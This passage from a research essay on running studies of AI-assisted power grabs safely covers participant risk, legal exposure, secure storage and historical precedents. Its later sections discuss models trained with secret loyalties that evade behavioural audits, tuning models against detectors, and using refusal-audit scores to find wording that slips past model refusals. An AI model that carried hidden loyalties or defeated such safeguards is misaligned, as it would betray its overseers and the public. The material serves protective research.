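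Evidence about AI red-teamers is more relevant. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to make language models produce harmful output. In a survey, the workers mostly said they enjoyed the task and felt motivated by making AI less harmful. In 2025 Pendse and colleagues argued that red-teaming carries a risk beyond exposure to unpleasant text, because testers have to think like an abuser and keep the conversation going. They drew their recommendations from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, who face similar demands. Their argument is by analogy and doesn't measure how often red-teamers are harmed, but their advice is inexpensive to follow. Researchers who simulate power grabs can keep sessions short, give participants a routine for leaving the role, as actors have, and pay for a counsellor who doesn't report to the research team.

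### Legal exposure

The crime of conspiracy requires a real agreement. In England, people must agree on a course of action that would be a crime if they carried it out as they intended. In the United States, agreeing to overthrow the government by force is one form of seditious conspiracy, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Four participants who have agreed only to write researchers a plan for overthrowing a government have committed neither crime, even though they look like conspirators.

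That protection depends on what participants intend, which a transcript cannot prove. If two participants start to intend the harm they are planning, the ethics approval will not protect them. US federal conspiracy law requires at least two people who truly agree, but many states can convict one person who sincerely agrees with someone who is pretending.

Former insiders face extra legal risks. Retired regular officers who draw US military pay remain subject to military law, and former officials may have sworn to keep secrets that would improve a plan. The team should tell them to use only public information and should pay for them to get independent legal advice before they sign anything.

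Possessing a plan can be a crime even when nobody has agreed to carry it out. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to make or possess, without a reasonable excuse, a record likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant meant to use it. The Act's definition of terrorism covers serious violence that aims to influence the government for a political cause, so a plan for a violent coup could easily qualify as such a record.

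In May 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a politics student at the University of Nottingham, and his friend Hicham Yezza, who worked at the university, under the Terrorism Act. Sabir had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for research and sent it to Yezza. Police held both men for about a week and released them without charge over the manual, then rearrested Yezza on immigration grounds. In 2011 the police paid Sabir £20,000 to settle a claim over the arrest.

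In 2019, Parliament named academic research as a reasonable excuse and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. Sabir would have a clearer defence today, but a defence may not prevent an arrest. It also protects a researcher better than a paid participant who has taken a plan home. Participants should therefore work only on the team's machines and keep no copies, and the study's budget should cover a lawyer for any participant who needs one because of the research.

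### Confidentiality

Researchers cannot always keep a promise of secrecy. From 2001 to 2006, the Belfast Project at Boston College recorded former republican and loyalist paramilitaries talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The interviewees understood that the college would keep their tapes sealed until their deaths. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting on a UK treaty request, subpoenaed interviews connected with the 1972 murder of Jean McConville. The courts ruled that the promise of confidentiality did not defeat the subpoenas, although an appeals court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11.

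Police arrested the Sinn Féin leader Gerry Adams in 2014 and released him without charge. Prosecutors also tried to use tapes against Ivor Bell, a veteran republican. In 2019, five years into the case, a judge ruled the tapes inadmissible and the jury found Bell not guilty. The interviewees' agreement had not warned them that the college could protect the tapes only as far as American law allowed.

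Researchers who simulate power grabs should warn participants that they may not be able to keep everything confidential. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality can let researchers refuse to identify participants in court, but the National Institutes of Health issues these certificates for health-related research, and a study of coups may not qualify. In the UK, it is a crime to withhold information that could help prevent an act of terrorism, so researchers there cannot lawfully promise complete secrecy.

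The team can also collect less identifying information. Hong and colleagues gave participants code names such as "Wise Wolf" for daily use and secret identifiers for their samples. But code names are not enough when participants write for days, because their writing style and stories about former jobs can identify them. The team should remove identifying details early and destroy the list that links names to codes as soon as follow-up ends.

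Keeping few records to protect participants conflicts with good scientific practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for making results credible. They say researchers should show that they measured the right thing, that AI caused the difference, and that the statistics support the claim. Researchers should also state which people and settings the claim applies to, let others check the work, collect several kinds of data on participants, and deposit the outputs where others can reuse them. This is excellent advice for most trials, but in a power-grab trial a court could demand any additional recording, or a thief could steal it. An independent statistician could instead check the analysis on the team's own machines, and the team could publish only scores that don't identify anyone. Outsiders would then have to trust the statistician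 more than the guidelines recommend.

### What people should know before they agree

The consent form should tell participants:

- that the study concerns illegitimate seizures of power, and which part of one they will work on;
- that the AI may suggest cruel or disturbing things that the researchers cannot predict;
- that they may have to explain their participation to an employer or the police years later;
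- who will read what they write, how long the team will keep it, and who could force the team to hand it over;
- what behaviour the researchers would report to the authorities;
- what they will be paid if they leave early;
- who will pay for counselling or a lawyer, and for how long.

A researcher should go through the consent form with each participant and ask them to explain the main risks in their own words. Any nondisclosure agreement should leave participants free to talk to a doctor, a lawyer, the ethics board, the police or a legislator. Otherwise it could stop them from reporting misconduct by the team.

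Researchers sometimes have reason to withhold a study's purpose. If people organizing an imaginary festival know that the researchers are interested in coups, they may become suspicious of each other, which would spoil the comparison. Withholding the purpose is defensible here because the task is harmless. Participants should still agree in advance not to be told the full purpose until later, learn it on the day they finish, and be able to withdraw their data if they object.

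None of this would justify disguising part of a real power grab. Someone who thinks they are writing a memo about a company merger might strongly object to helping plan a purge of a civil service, and if they learn the truth afterwards, it is too late to refuse. Researchers can tell participants the subject without revealing the exact hypothesis or what the other group is doing.

### Leaving and stopping

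The right to leave is harder to protect in a team than when each participant works alone. If one of four people quits, the other three may not be able to finish, and they know who let them down. The researchers should let participants leave by telling someone outside the team, without giving a reason, and should have a substitute ready. They should also explain that they can delete the personal data of someone who leaves but cannot remove that person's ideas from the group's work.

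Refusals are also evidence in a power-grab study, because Forethought's argument depends on AI doing what people refuse to do. For example, a participant without AI might refuse to draft an unlawful order, while a participant with AI has the model draft it. Hong and colleagues counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished, the standard way to handle dropouts. A power-grab trial should also record which participants left for moral reasons, if they are willing to say. Some participants dissented even in Mouton and colleagues' study, where one cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

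The team should write its stopping rules before recruitment and give the power to stop the study to someone whose career does not depend on the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift* recommends observing novices at all times, for safety as well as data. In a power-grab study, the observers need to know what to look for.

| What the observer sees | What the team does |
|---|---|
| A participant is clearly distressed | Takes the person out of the session to see the counsellor, with full pay for the day |
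| A participant writes about a real person as a target | Pauses the group and removes the name from its files |
| A participant contacts someone outside the study about the plan | Cuts off the group's access, warns the person contacted and informs the ethics board |
| A group does the decisive step much sooner than expected | Ends its session and locks its files |
| Someone copies material out of the system | Stops every group until the team knows what has gone |
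| The decision-maker has already acted | Ends the study, because the remaining sessions have no purpose |

### Debriefing and follow-up

Burger told his participants the whole truth within seconds. Researchers who simulate power grabs should be just as quick to explain anything they have hidden, but they should not tell participants everything. If the judges found that a plan would fail because of one mistake, explaining the mistake would help the participants make a plan that works. The researchers can discuss how participants felt, remind them that the role was an assignment, and describe the results in general terms. They should withhold the judges' comments and say in the consent form that they will.

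The debriefing is also a good time to collect notes and close accounts. Participants should be able to speak privately as well as with their group, since someone upset by a teammate's enthusiasm is unlikely to say so in front of that teammate.

A single conversation can miss harm that appears later. The team could contact participants after a week, three months and a year to ask about sleep, regret and trouble at work. It should also ask whether anyone has approached them for information about the study, because what they know could make them targets. Participants may ignore these messages without losing pay. The team should not use follow-up to monitor their politics or social media, because that would amount to keeping a watch list of volunteers.

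### If a participant means it

Almost everything participants say in a coup exercise would sound alarming anywhere else, so their words in role are poor evidence of what they intend. Observers should look at what participants do out of role. Anger with the government alone doesn't deserve attention, but a participant does if they ask how to keep a copy of the material, try to meet teammates secretly after the study, or want to know whether a method would work against a particular real minister. A code word that means "I am speaking as myself" helps everyone tell when a participant is out of role.

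When an observer is worried about a participant, the team should first quietly suspend the participant's access without stopping their pay, and preserve the relevant records. The counsellor and a lawyer from outside the team can then talk to the participant and look for an innocent explanation. Dangerous participants are rare, so most alarms will be false, and a report to the police can ruin an innocent person's career. But if the participant has a specific target and has taken a step towards it, the team should report the threat at once and warn anyone in immediate danger. It should hand over only the records relevant to the threat, since the other participants have done nothing wrong.

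Deciding whom to tell is hard if the participant has ties to the government or the developer. A former officer who wants to help the head of government seize power may have friends in the agency that would receive the report. Before recruiting anyone, the team should therefore agree with its lawyer on a second recipient outside that agency's chain of command, such as a legislative committee or a prosecutor who does not answer to the executive. UK researchers must still tell the police if the information could help prevent terrorism, but they can tell the second recipient on the same day.

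## Designing tasks and storing results so that no playbook is left behind

After the experiment ends, the team still has everything the study produced, and some of it might save a plotter months of work. The team should work out which outputs would be dangerous before it writes the first task, because not creating a dangerous file is safer than trying to protect it.

### Seven kinds of material

A full-plan study can leave behind the scenario, the prompts, the participants' plans, transcripts of what the AI told them, the judges' scoring guide, agent software, and models with reduced safeguards or deliberate alterations. Four properties determine how much each would help a plotter.

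*Specificity* is how closely the material describes particular people, places and actions. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish illustrate it with a made-up country whose water supply is vulnerable to a biological agent. To prevent harm, one researcher reports the vulnerability and another publishes detailed ways to exploit it, but the detailed version would help a terrorist far more. *Completeness* is how little a plotter would still have to work out. *Novelty* depends on whether a plotter could get the same thing elsewhere, so it determines the marginal risk. A plan is also more dangerous if someone has *tested* it, because people who fail at a coup rarely get to try again.

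The table ranks the materials from a full-plan study, with the most dangerous at the top.

| Material | Specific? | Complete? | Novel? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plans with judges' scores | Yes | Yes | Often | By experts |
| Agent software | Adapts to any target | If it ran the whole task | Yes | By running it |
| Scoring guide | No | Covers every part | Partly | Rests on experts' judgement |
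| AI transcripts | Yes | In scattered pieces | Partly | Rarely |
| Safeguard-reduced or altered model | No | Contains no plan | Depends on public models | Yes |
| Prompts | Seldom | No | If they defeat safeguards | Against one model |
| Scenario | If the country is real | No | No | No |

The order is a judgement and changes with time. A plan that depends on particular ministers becomes outdated when they leave office, but agent software does not, and it may improve when someone connects it to a newer model. Agent software can also produce dangerous files without any participants. *Biorisk-gym* (2026), a hackathon paper on automated tests of models' biological abilities, warns that such tests generate highly sensitive protocols and proposes tiered access to them. Most prompts matter much less. PowerBench's requests, for example, do not name a method.

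Desk research can also produce a document that belongs near the top of the table. In 2026 a researcher asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund for $94,000 to spend nine months modelling how a small group could use AI to gain decisive power. In the proposal, the researcher identifies two main risks: politicization and that the work might provide a "plausible playbook" for concentrating power. The researcher promises to red-team the results, ask trusted experts for private feedback, and redact or restrict anything too sensitive.

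These precautions are sensible, but two parts of the plan work against them. It would estimate how likely each pathway is, which gives readers a ranking of routes to power. And when an expert explains why a pathway would fail, the explanation also shows how to fix it. The researcher needs these corrections to assess the threat accurately, but could use them to choose defences without writing down the repaired pathway. The budget covers salaries, a workshop, computing and travel, and has no separate line for secure storage.

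### The experiment that designed a bomb

The clearest precedent comes from nuclear weapons. In 1964 four countries had tested the bomb, and American analysts called the unknown next one the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether such a country could design a bomb from public information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the laboratory gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined them in March 1965. None had worked on weapons.

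*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes the rules the physicists received. They could read anything unclassified and ask for calculations or imagined experiments, which laboratory staff would carry out using only public techniques. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing. They could assume any material could be made in any shape, which removed manufacturing from the problem.

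The physicists finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory gave them the result of a "hypothetical test", its calculation of how the device would have performed. A State Department announcement later that year described the design as workable. The laboratory's attempt to measure a danger had produced a weapon design that, according to one account quoted by the National Security Archive, a machine shop could have used to build the device.

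US law treats most information about nuclear explosives as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if it comes entirely from public sources. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment therefore needed security clearances for their own ideas. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explained in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that only two facts were unclassified: the laboratory had run the experiment with unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Almost any further detail was secret. No comparable law automatically covers a coup plan that a university produces, so the university has to rely on the precautions it builds into the study.

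The Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995 but withheld the entire list of publications the physicists had read, as the National Security Archive noted. Anyone could have found those publications in a library, but the list would have shown which ones were worth reading. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard. Participants' search histories and reading lists in a power-grab study deserve the same protection, even when every item on them is public.

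It is less clear that the design would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the designers to expect an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". But Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the released summary report contains no evidence that anyone except the designers expected the design to work as planned. The laboratory's reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein adds that designing a bomb on paper is a long way from building one.

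Wellerstein's doubts show a drawback of secrecy, even though they don't make the design safe to publish. Nearly sixty years after the experiment, outsiders still can't check its main result. If researchers kept everything about a power-grab study secret, the public would also have to take its warning on trust.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A bomb design works in any country and stays useful for decades, whereas a coup plan is specific to one country and soon goes out of date. But a bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, while a head of government who steals a coup plan already has the soldiers and officials needed to carry it out.

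### Why scoring is dangerous

Two Livermore scientists, Eby and Germain, reviewed the Nth Country design using computer codes that its designers didn't have. The design contained what three newcomers could work out from public sources, but the critique added experienced weapon designers' views on where they had gone wrong, which is presumably why the released version is mostly blacked out. Officials at the later briefings also asked the three newcomers what information they would now tell spies to steal, and the Energy Department has withheld the answer.

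Judges' scores can make the plans from a power-grab study more useful to a thief. Suppose participants write 40 plans, and two of them would work. A thief who steals only the plans and picks one at random has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a workable one. A thief who also has the scores can start with the plans the judges ranked highest. The judges' comments may also explain how to fix the other 38.

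A scoring guide is dangerous without any plans attached, because AI can supply those. If each plan that an AI drafts has a chance *s* of being workable, the chance that *n* independent drafts include at least one workable plan is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s)^n$$

When s is 5 per cent and n is 50, P is about 92 per cent. Without a guide, the plotter has no good way to tell which of the 50 drafts are best. Another AI could use a guide to grade them and send the best back for revision. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a tool that examines models' refusals of dangerous biology requests, similarly warns that an adversary could use its scores as feedback to find wording that gets past a model's refusals. The tool's licence prohibits harmful use, and users must sign an attestation to see the most sensitive content. These measures may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but they are unlikely to restrain someone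 planning to overthrow a government.

The guide helps a plotter only if high scores predict success in the real world. Nobody can test this by running real coups, so judges may be worse at scoring plans than they think. But the team also wants the scores to predict success, and making them more accurate makes the guide more dangerous.

Researchers can reduce the hazard by scoring only what the decision-maker needs. In the trial of four-person covert organizations, the AI company would base its decision on how long teams went undiscovered. The researchers can measure that without ranking the plans or asking anyone to describe a good one. If they need judges, each judge can enter a number for one component and write no comments. The researchers can store the numbers apart from the plans and destroy the list that connects them once someone has checked the analysis. However, judges with less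 detailed criteria will agree less often, so the researchers will need more judges or have to accept less precise results.

### Coups are already in the bookshops

Anyone can buy a book on how to carry out a coup. The strategist Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968 and revised it in 2016. Kirkus Reviews (1969) called it a technical manual. With such a book on sale for more than half a century, a few more plans might seem to add very little.

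The book's history gives this objection some support. The publisher of Luttwak's revised edition says on its page that the book's step-by-step account also inspired precautions against coups. Evidence that plotters learn from such books is thin. Hebditch, who co-wrote another coup manual, writes that the FBI seized a copy in a raid on people planning a coup in Georgia, but the reviewer in Small Wars Journal complained that it was hard to tell the manual's facts from its fiction.

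Luttwak's book, however, offers general knowledge. It draws on more than 300 attempted coups in 70 countries, and Kirkus Reviews observed that it lays down no rigid rules, because circumstances vary so much. A reader would still have to work out how to apply it to a particular government today, with nobody to point out mistakes. A participant's plan might already be current, fitted to one country, and corrected by former officials or by an AI that had checked it for flaws.

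AI complicates this distinction, because a public model might do the fitting for anyone who owns the book. The study adds most to what is already public where public models refuse the task or do it badly, or where experts have corrected the result. A team can check this on one harmless component by comparing the participants' work with what a public model writes from public books. If the two are equally good, the team can spend its security budget protecting the judges' corrections.

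### Tasks whose answers are hard to reuse

Setting a task in an invented state makes the resulting plans less specific, but not if the team only renames a real country's institutions, because anyone who steals the plans can change the names back. It would be better to combine features of several countries, then show the briefing to regional experts and an AI model and ask which country it describes. If they name the same country, the briefing needs more work.

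An invented state can bias the results in either direction. AI can't use what it has learned about real ministries, so the trial may understate how much it helps a plotter. But the briefing gives participants facts that a real plotter would have to collect without arousing suspicion, which makes the task too easy. The team could estimate part of the bias by testing a harmless task, such as reorganizing a postal service, in both a real country and an invented one. If AI helps twice as much with the real country's postal service, the main trial probably understates its help to a plotter.

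Researchers can also leave out a step, as Livermore did with manufacturing in the Nth Country Experiment. In a power-grab study, the briefing might state that the plotters have already won the support of a powerful official, so that nobody plans how to get it. The best step to omit is one that would be hard for a plotter and the decision-maker doesn't need to know about. But researchers who omit a step can't report that their teams "could have taken power". Wellerstein criticizes people who cite the Nth Country Experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design, and a coup study with a missing step would be open to similar misuse.

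Dividing the work among teams, as in the component study on the ladder of designs, keeps participants from seeing a whole plan, but someone could still assemble one from the researchers' files. The researchers can prevent this by setting each component in a different invented state, much as OpenAI used a different biological agent for each part of its test. They should also divide the supervision, or the lead researcher alone will know everything. The drawback is that nobody learns whether the components would work together.

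If a team uses all of these controls, the study may become so artificial that nobody acts on it. In the invented full-plan example, the expected benefit was 20 units and misuse would add 1,000 units of harm. A control that made the study a quarter less likely to change a decision would reduce the expected benefit by 5 units, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of misuse by more than half a percentage point.

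### Models with secret loyalties

A team can't black out part of a model the way it can black out a paragraph of a plan. This matters most for models deliberately altered to have secret loyalties. A study of how a chief executive might seize power could need such a model, for example to test whether staff would notice an AI secretly serving its maker.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues posted in May 2026, proposes building models with secret loyalties to test defences against them. A commenter called this "a very dual use technology". One co-author, speaking only personally, agreed but thought researchers needed good prototypes and knew no better way to get defences ready in time. The co-author suggested building the models and publishing what researchers learned from them, but not how they were made. The commenter accepted this as a fair answer.

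How much withholding the method helps depends on how new it is. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a related paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, states that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models and that these loyalties can evade audits of a model's outward behaviour. Hiding another such method would protect very little. The research agenda leaves open whether anyone can build a model that judges for itself when and how to serve whoever it is secretly loyal to. A working method for that would be new and would deserve much stricter protection.

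Researchers have differed on how much to release. Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a weekend event in July, invited people to build models with secret loyalties and required no previous experience with the subject. For *LoyalLens*, 2vane published a detector from the event but withheld the code for making the altered models, citing the event's dual-use policy. Those models favoured fictional parties. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 openly posted ten altered models and concealed only which real parties they favoured.

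Even a detector can help an attacker, who could keep changing a model until the detector no longer found its hidden loyalty, just as a plotter could revise a plan against a scoring guide. LoyalLens compares a suspect model with a closely matched clean one. The person who altered the model can easily make a clean copy, but an outside auditor may not have one. Auditors need detectors, so this isn't a good reason to keep all of them secret, but a team could hold back one or two for final checks.

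The hackathon also offered a safer way to involve many people. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, written by a participant, describes how the organizers gave finished models with unknown loyalties to people working on detection, who could practise finding a loyalty without learning how to install one. In a power-grab study, two or three specialists should likewise make the model, and everyone else should see only the finished version.

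Restricting downloads is a weaker protection. Alamerton released *sl-organism-c-7b*, a model for a detection challenge, only to participants and safety researchers who shared their contact details and accepted conditions. The page showed 1,562 downloads in a month. Some of these may be repeat downloads, and the model is a small research example, so the harm is probably slight. But it would be hard to vet that many users or to get every copy back, so a team with a more dangerous model should let outsiders test it on the team's machines.

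### Computers, logs and deletion dates

Participants should work on computers with no internet connection. This prevents them from sending files out and prevents an AI agent from contacting real officials. It also removes the live news and search engines that a real plotter would use, though the team can partly replace these with a saved collection of web pages. The team also needs a model that runs on its own machines, which may rule out the most capable models.

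Isolating people also has drawbacks. Livermore kept its designers away from the weapons staff because a raised eyebrow might have given them a hint. The committee and support staff also did only what the designers asked. Dobson and colleagues report that the laboratory knew this second rule might hinder the experiment and would differ from conditions in a real Nth country. Frank thought the designers had lost the vital experience of defending their ideas before equally talented colleagues. The designers put off some requests because they didn't want to look foolish in front of senior scientists. Participants in a coup study may likewise do worse than real plotters, who can argue with one another freely.

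An access log records who opened each file and when. Livermore numbered the 109 copies of its 1969 report, and the copy that went to Congress's atomic energy committee has a sheet for readers to initial and date. The designers also listed the laboratory buildings they had entered and any remarks by colleagues that might have revealed something. This list mattered for the science as well as for secrecy, because a single hint could have undermined their claim to have used only public sources. In an uplift study, a log can similarly show whether someone in the group without AI saw another team's AI-assisted work.

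People who read a dangerous plan may remember it even if the team logs their access, and participants who know that the team is recording them may be more cautious than a plotter would be. The log also lists everyone who has seen the plan, so the team should guard the log as carefully as the plan.

Deletion has no effect on how participants behave if it happens after the study, and it may be the most valuable control of all. If thieves have a chance *a* of stealing a file in any one year, and the risk stays constant, the chance that they steal it within *t* years is

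$$P = 1 - (1 - a)^t$$

If the annual risk of theft is 2 per cent, the chance of a theft is about 0.5 per cent over three months and 18 per cent over ten years. The full-plan study in the invented example was worth running only if the chance of misuse stayed below 1.5 per cent. If every theft led to misuse, the study would pass that limit after about nine months of storage, even without counting possible misuse by participants who remember the plan. Plans go out of date, which reduces the harm from a late theft, but agent software may not.

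Files can last for decades if nobody deletes them. When the National Security Archive published Livermore's 1969 report in 2025, the Energy Department was still withholding most of its contents. The Archive has appealed, arguing that the department may have withheld details it had already released in the earlier summary.

The team should set a deletion date for each kind of material before the study begins. It can keep the scores but delete the full plans as soon as a second group of judges has rescored a sample of them. The rescoring has to come first because nobody can rescore deleted plans to settle a later dispute. Deletion has to include backups, judges' copies and anything on a developer's servers. If a court or investigator asks for a file, the team must suspend the schedule, because destroying evidence can be a crime.

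The team should give any files it can't yet delete to an independent custodian, under the arrangement in which any two of three holders can open them. Researchers who want to repeat an analysis may have to wait several days for access. The custodian needs to store the files and refuse improper requests, but doesn't need to read them. If the team loses its funding or breaks up, the agreement should require the custodian to delete everything on the agreed date without waiting for instructions, unless a court or the dual-use panel has ordered a delay.

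## Preparing for the study to be taken for a plot

A team that deletes every dangerous file can still be accused of planning a coup. People may fear that a virus will escape from a biology laboratory, but they seldom suspect the biologists of wanting to seize power. A simulated power grab has a plotter, opponents and a sequence of moves, so someone who finds a few pages without the cover sheet could sincerely mistake them for a real plan. Others may know that it is an exercise but call it a plot to discredit the participants. Longview Philanthropy's warning to applicants about politicization applies to both cases.

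An accusation of plotting can destroy a study's value even if nobody believes it for long. In the invented example, the component study was worth running as long as the chance of misuse stayed below 7 per cent. If a scandal made the decision-maker half as likely to act on the result, that limit would fall to 1 per cent. The accusation could also help a real plotter, because a head of government who claims that opponents have rehearsed a coup has an excuse for emergency powers.

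### Project Camelot

In 1964 the US Army asked the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), which American University in Washington ran with Army money, to study why revolutions happen and how to prevent them. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (2007), by the historian Joy Rohde, describes the plan for the study, which SORO called Project Camelot. Over three to four years, at a cost of $4 million to $6 million, social scientists would build a model to predict when a society would turn violent. They would test it on 21 past conflicts and then on five countries that seemed close to revolution. Many of the researchers hoped their work would give the Army alternatives to force.

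Camelot was not secret, but SORO described it differently to different readers. In December 1964 it mailed a description of the project to scholars who might want to join, which Horowitz (1967) reprinted in *Project Camelot and Chile*. SORO told scholars that the project would advance theory, while the Army's internal task statement, which had "Predicting and Influencing Social Change" in its title, described it as a way to help plan operations in developing countries.

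The trouble started in Chile, where SORO had no plans to do research. In spring 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, arranged with SORO to sound out Chilean scholars during a trip there. Nutini told them the National Science Foundation was paying for the project. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was teaching in Santiago, had recently turned down an invitation to join Camelot and had a copy of the task statement, which named the Army as sponsor. He showed it to Chilean colleagues. Newspapers on the left and the right called Camelot a Pentagon plot, and a committee of Chile's Chamber of Deputies announced an investigation. The timing was especially bad because US troops had landed in the Dominican Republic that April.

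The US ambassador, who had known nothing about Nutini's visit, sent an angry cable to Washington. On 8 July, hours before a congressional inquiry was due to begin, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled the project, which had not yet collected any data.

TRANSCEND Media Service's *Whistleblowing for Equitable Geopolitics Part 2* credits Galtung with ending Camelot. Rohde puts more weight on a quarrel between the State and Defense Departments over control of foreign policy. State Department officials already disliked the project, and the outcry gave them a way to stop it. The two explanations are compatible and together suggest that an accusation does the most damage when a powerful rival of the sponsor can use it.

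Other researchers suffered too. Chile's Chamber of Deputies denounced Dale Johnson, an American studying the country's industrialists, for "Yankee espionage". A Chilean sociologist who had once welcomed American colleagues told Lewis Diuguid, a reporter visiting Santiago for *A Year After Camelot* (1966), "we are very careful" now.

Historians disagree about the effect on American social science. Some describe a turning point, when scholars stopped believing that military-funded research could be objective. Rohde finds that few American social scientists drew that conclusion at the time and that many were angrier about the cancellation. Anthropologists adopted nonbinding ethical guidelines in 1967. The State Department gained the power to review government-funded research abroad and refused 6 of the first 284 studies.

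The Army responded by hiding the work better. The day after the cancellation, it told SORO to divide the research into small studies that would not look connected. The Pentagon classified more documents, and the Army barred SORO's staff from speaking publicly about their work. Several senior researchers left. A team simulating AI power grabs would also be tempted to become secretive if it came under attack, but secrecy would make the next leak look even more like a plot.

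### The Transition Integrity Project

Rosa Brooks, a law professor and former Pentagon official, and the historian Nils Gilman founded the Transition Integrity Project in December 2019. They feared that President Donald Trump might disrupt the 2020 election or refuse to leave office. In June 2020 the project ran four exercises with more than 100 participants, 67 of whom played a role. Its report, *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (Transition Integrity Project, 2020), describes seven teams, which played the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. Teams argued about whether each move would work, and referees and dice decided the outcome.

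The four exercises each began with a different election result. Two ended with Joe Biden taking office. The other two, one with an unclear result and one in which Trump had won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote, still had no agreed president on inauguration day. The players representing Trump cast doubt on the count in all four and were consistently more willing to break norms. The report concluded that an incumbent who ignores norms has a huge advantage, and that politics and street protest might settle a close election before the courts could.

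Biden's players broke norms too. After losing the Electoral College, they withdrew Biden's concession, backed rival slates of electors and encouraged western states to threaten secession. The report described all of this in turn-by-turn summaries that used the candidates' real names. It also advised planners they might face a "street fight, not a legal battle", although it repeatedly called for peaceful protest.

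The organizers published the report on 3 August, three months before the election. The same day, the conspiracy website InfoWars accused the project of working out how to overthrow Trump, according to Talking Points Memo's *How The Right Branded A Mock Election Exercise As A Dry Run*. The broadcaster Raheem Kassam told listeners that the group had "given their playbook away". In September Michael Anton, formerly on Trump's National Security Council staff, brought the charge to a much larger audience with *The Coming Coup?* (RealClearPolicy, 2020). Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon then built a speaking tour around it. The conservative campaign group Judicial Watch put the words "Seizing Power" on the cover of its bulletin *The Militant Left’s Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020). Several participants received threats.

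Some of the accusations were false. Anton wrote that the financier George Soros had funded the exercises, but The Forward's *A former Trump official dreamed up a George Soros-funded ‘coup’ conspiracy* checked tax filings and found no apparent financial link. Others distorted something real. In *From Death Threats to Lies* (The American Mind), Anton said that the report had promised a street fight if Biden lost. The report used the phrase "street fight" but made no such promise.

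Trump's players had anticipated the accusation. In the exercise where Trump won the Electoral College, they tried to provoke Biden's side into extreme moves so that they could accuse Democrats of an illegal coup. The organizers saw this tactic in June but do not seem to have been ready for it in September. Brooks had been through something similar in 2017, when Breitbart News reported that her column suggested a military coup, and death threats followed (The World, *Journalist says she was the target of an 'alt-right' lynch mob*, 2017).

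The organizers also made avoidable mistakes. Brooks told a reporter in July, in a passage quoted by Election Law Blog, that all the scenarios had ended in street violence and political impasse, but in the report, one ended in a successful transition. After Anton's article, The American Mind reported that Gilman had suggested Anton be killed by firing squad. Anton called this a death threat, and the argument shifted from the exercises' findings to the organizers' behavior.

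### The Democracy Futures Project

Brooks and Gilman tried again in 2024, with the journalist Barton Gellman and the attorney Miriam Rosenbaum. Their Democracy Futures Project ran the five exercises at the Brennan Center in which 175 people imagined an authoritarian president. Brooks wrote in The Bulwark that two took place on Zoom and three in person, and that the players included former senior officials from Trump's first administration. The organizers based the president's actions on Trump's public statements, according to the Brennan Center's description in *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*.

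Brooks described bleak results, with institutions that looked intact from outside while they crumbled within. After the election, Brooks wrote in The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring* that the country was not nearly ready.

The Brennan Center called the exercises nonpartisan, but some participants undermined that description. One player wrote in The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the core conclusion was that people should do everything they could to get out the vote for Kamala Harris. In *America's Dark Future*, Reed Galen recalled playing one of Trump's "ideological freaks". The Democracy Funders Network advertised *Preparing for Authoritarianism* (2024), a discussion of the exercises, as a way to help "pro-democracy allies".

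Even so, the project does not appear to have caused an uproar like the one in 2020. An established institute took responsibility for it, and its leaders mostly explained it in their own articles, whereas reporters had taken part in the 2020 exercises and published early accounts. The premise probably helped more, because the imagined president had already won the election. The players defending democracy had no result to overturn, so critics could not easily accuse them of rehearsing how to steal an election.

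### What differed

| | Camelot | Transition Integrity Project | Democracy Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | US Army | New group led by former officials and academics | Established policy institute |
| Openness | Unclassified, but a representative hid the sponsor | Detailed summaries with real names | Articles by leaders and players |
| Participants | Mostly American social scientists | Members of both parties | Members of both parties, including former Trump officials |
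| Villain | Foreign revolutionaries | Mainly Trump, though both sides broke norms | A president modelled on Trump |
| Timing | Weeks after a US military intervention | Report three months before an election | Exercises five to six months before an election |
| Main charge | Espionage | Planning a coup | Partisanship |

Three cases that differ in so many ways are too few to establish which difference mattered most. But none of these projects was secret, so openness is not enough to keep a study from being taken for a plot. Anton even treated publicity as evidence of guilt, arguing that Democrats were discussing the plot in public so that it would not look like one. No disclosure could satisfy a critic who reasons this way, so the realistic aim is to convince people who have not made up their minds.

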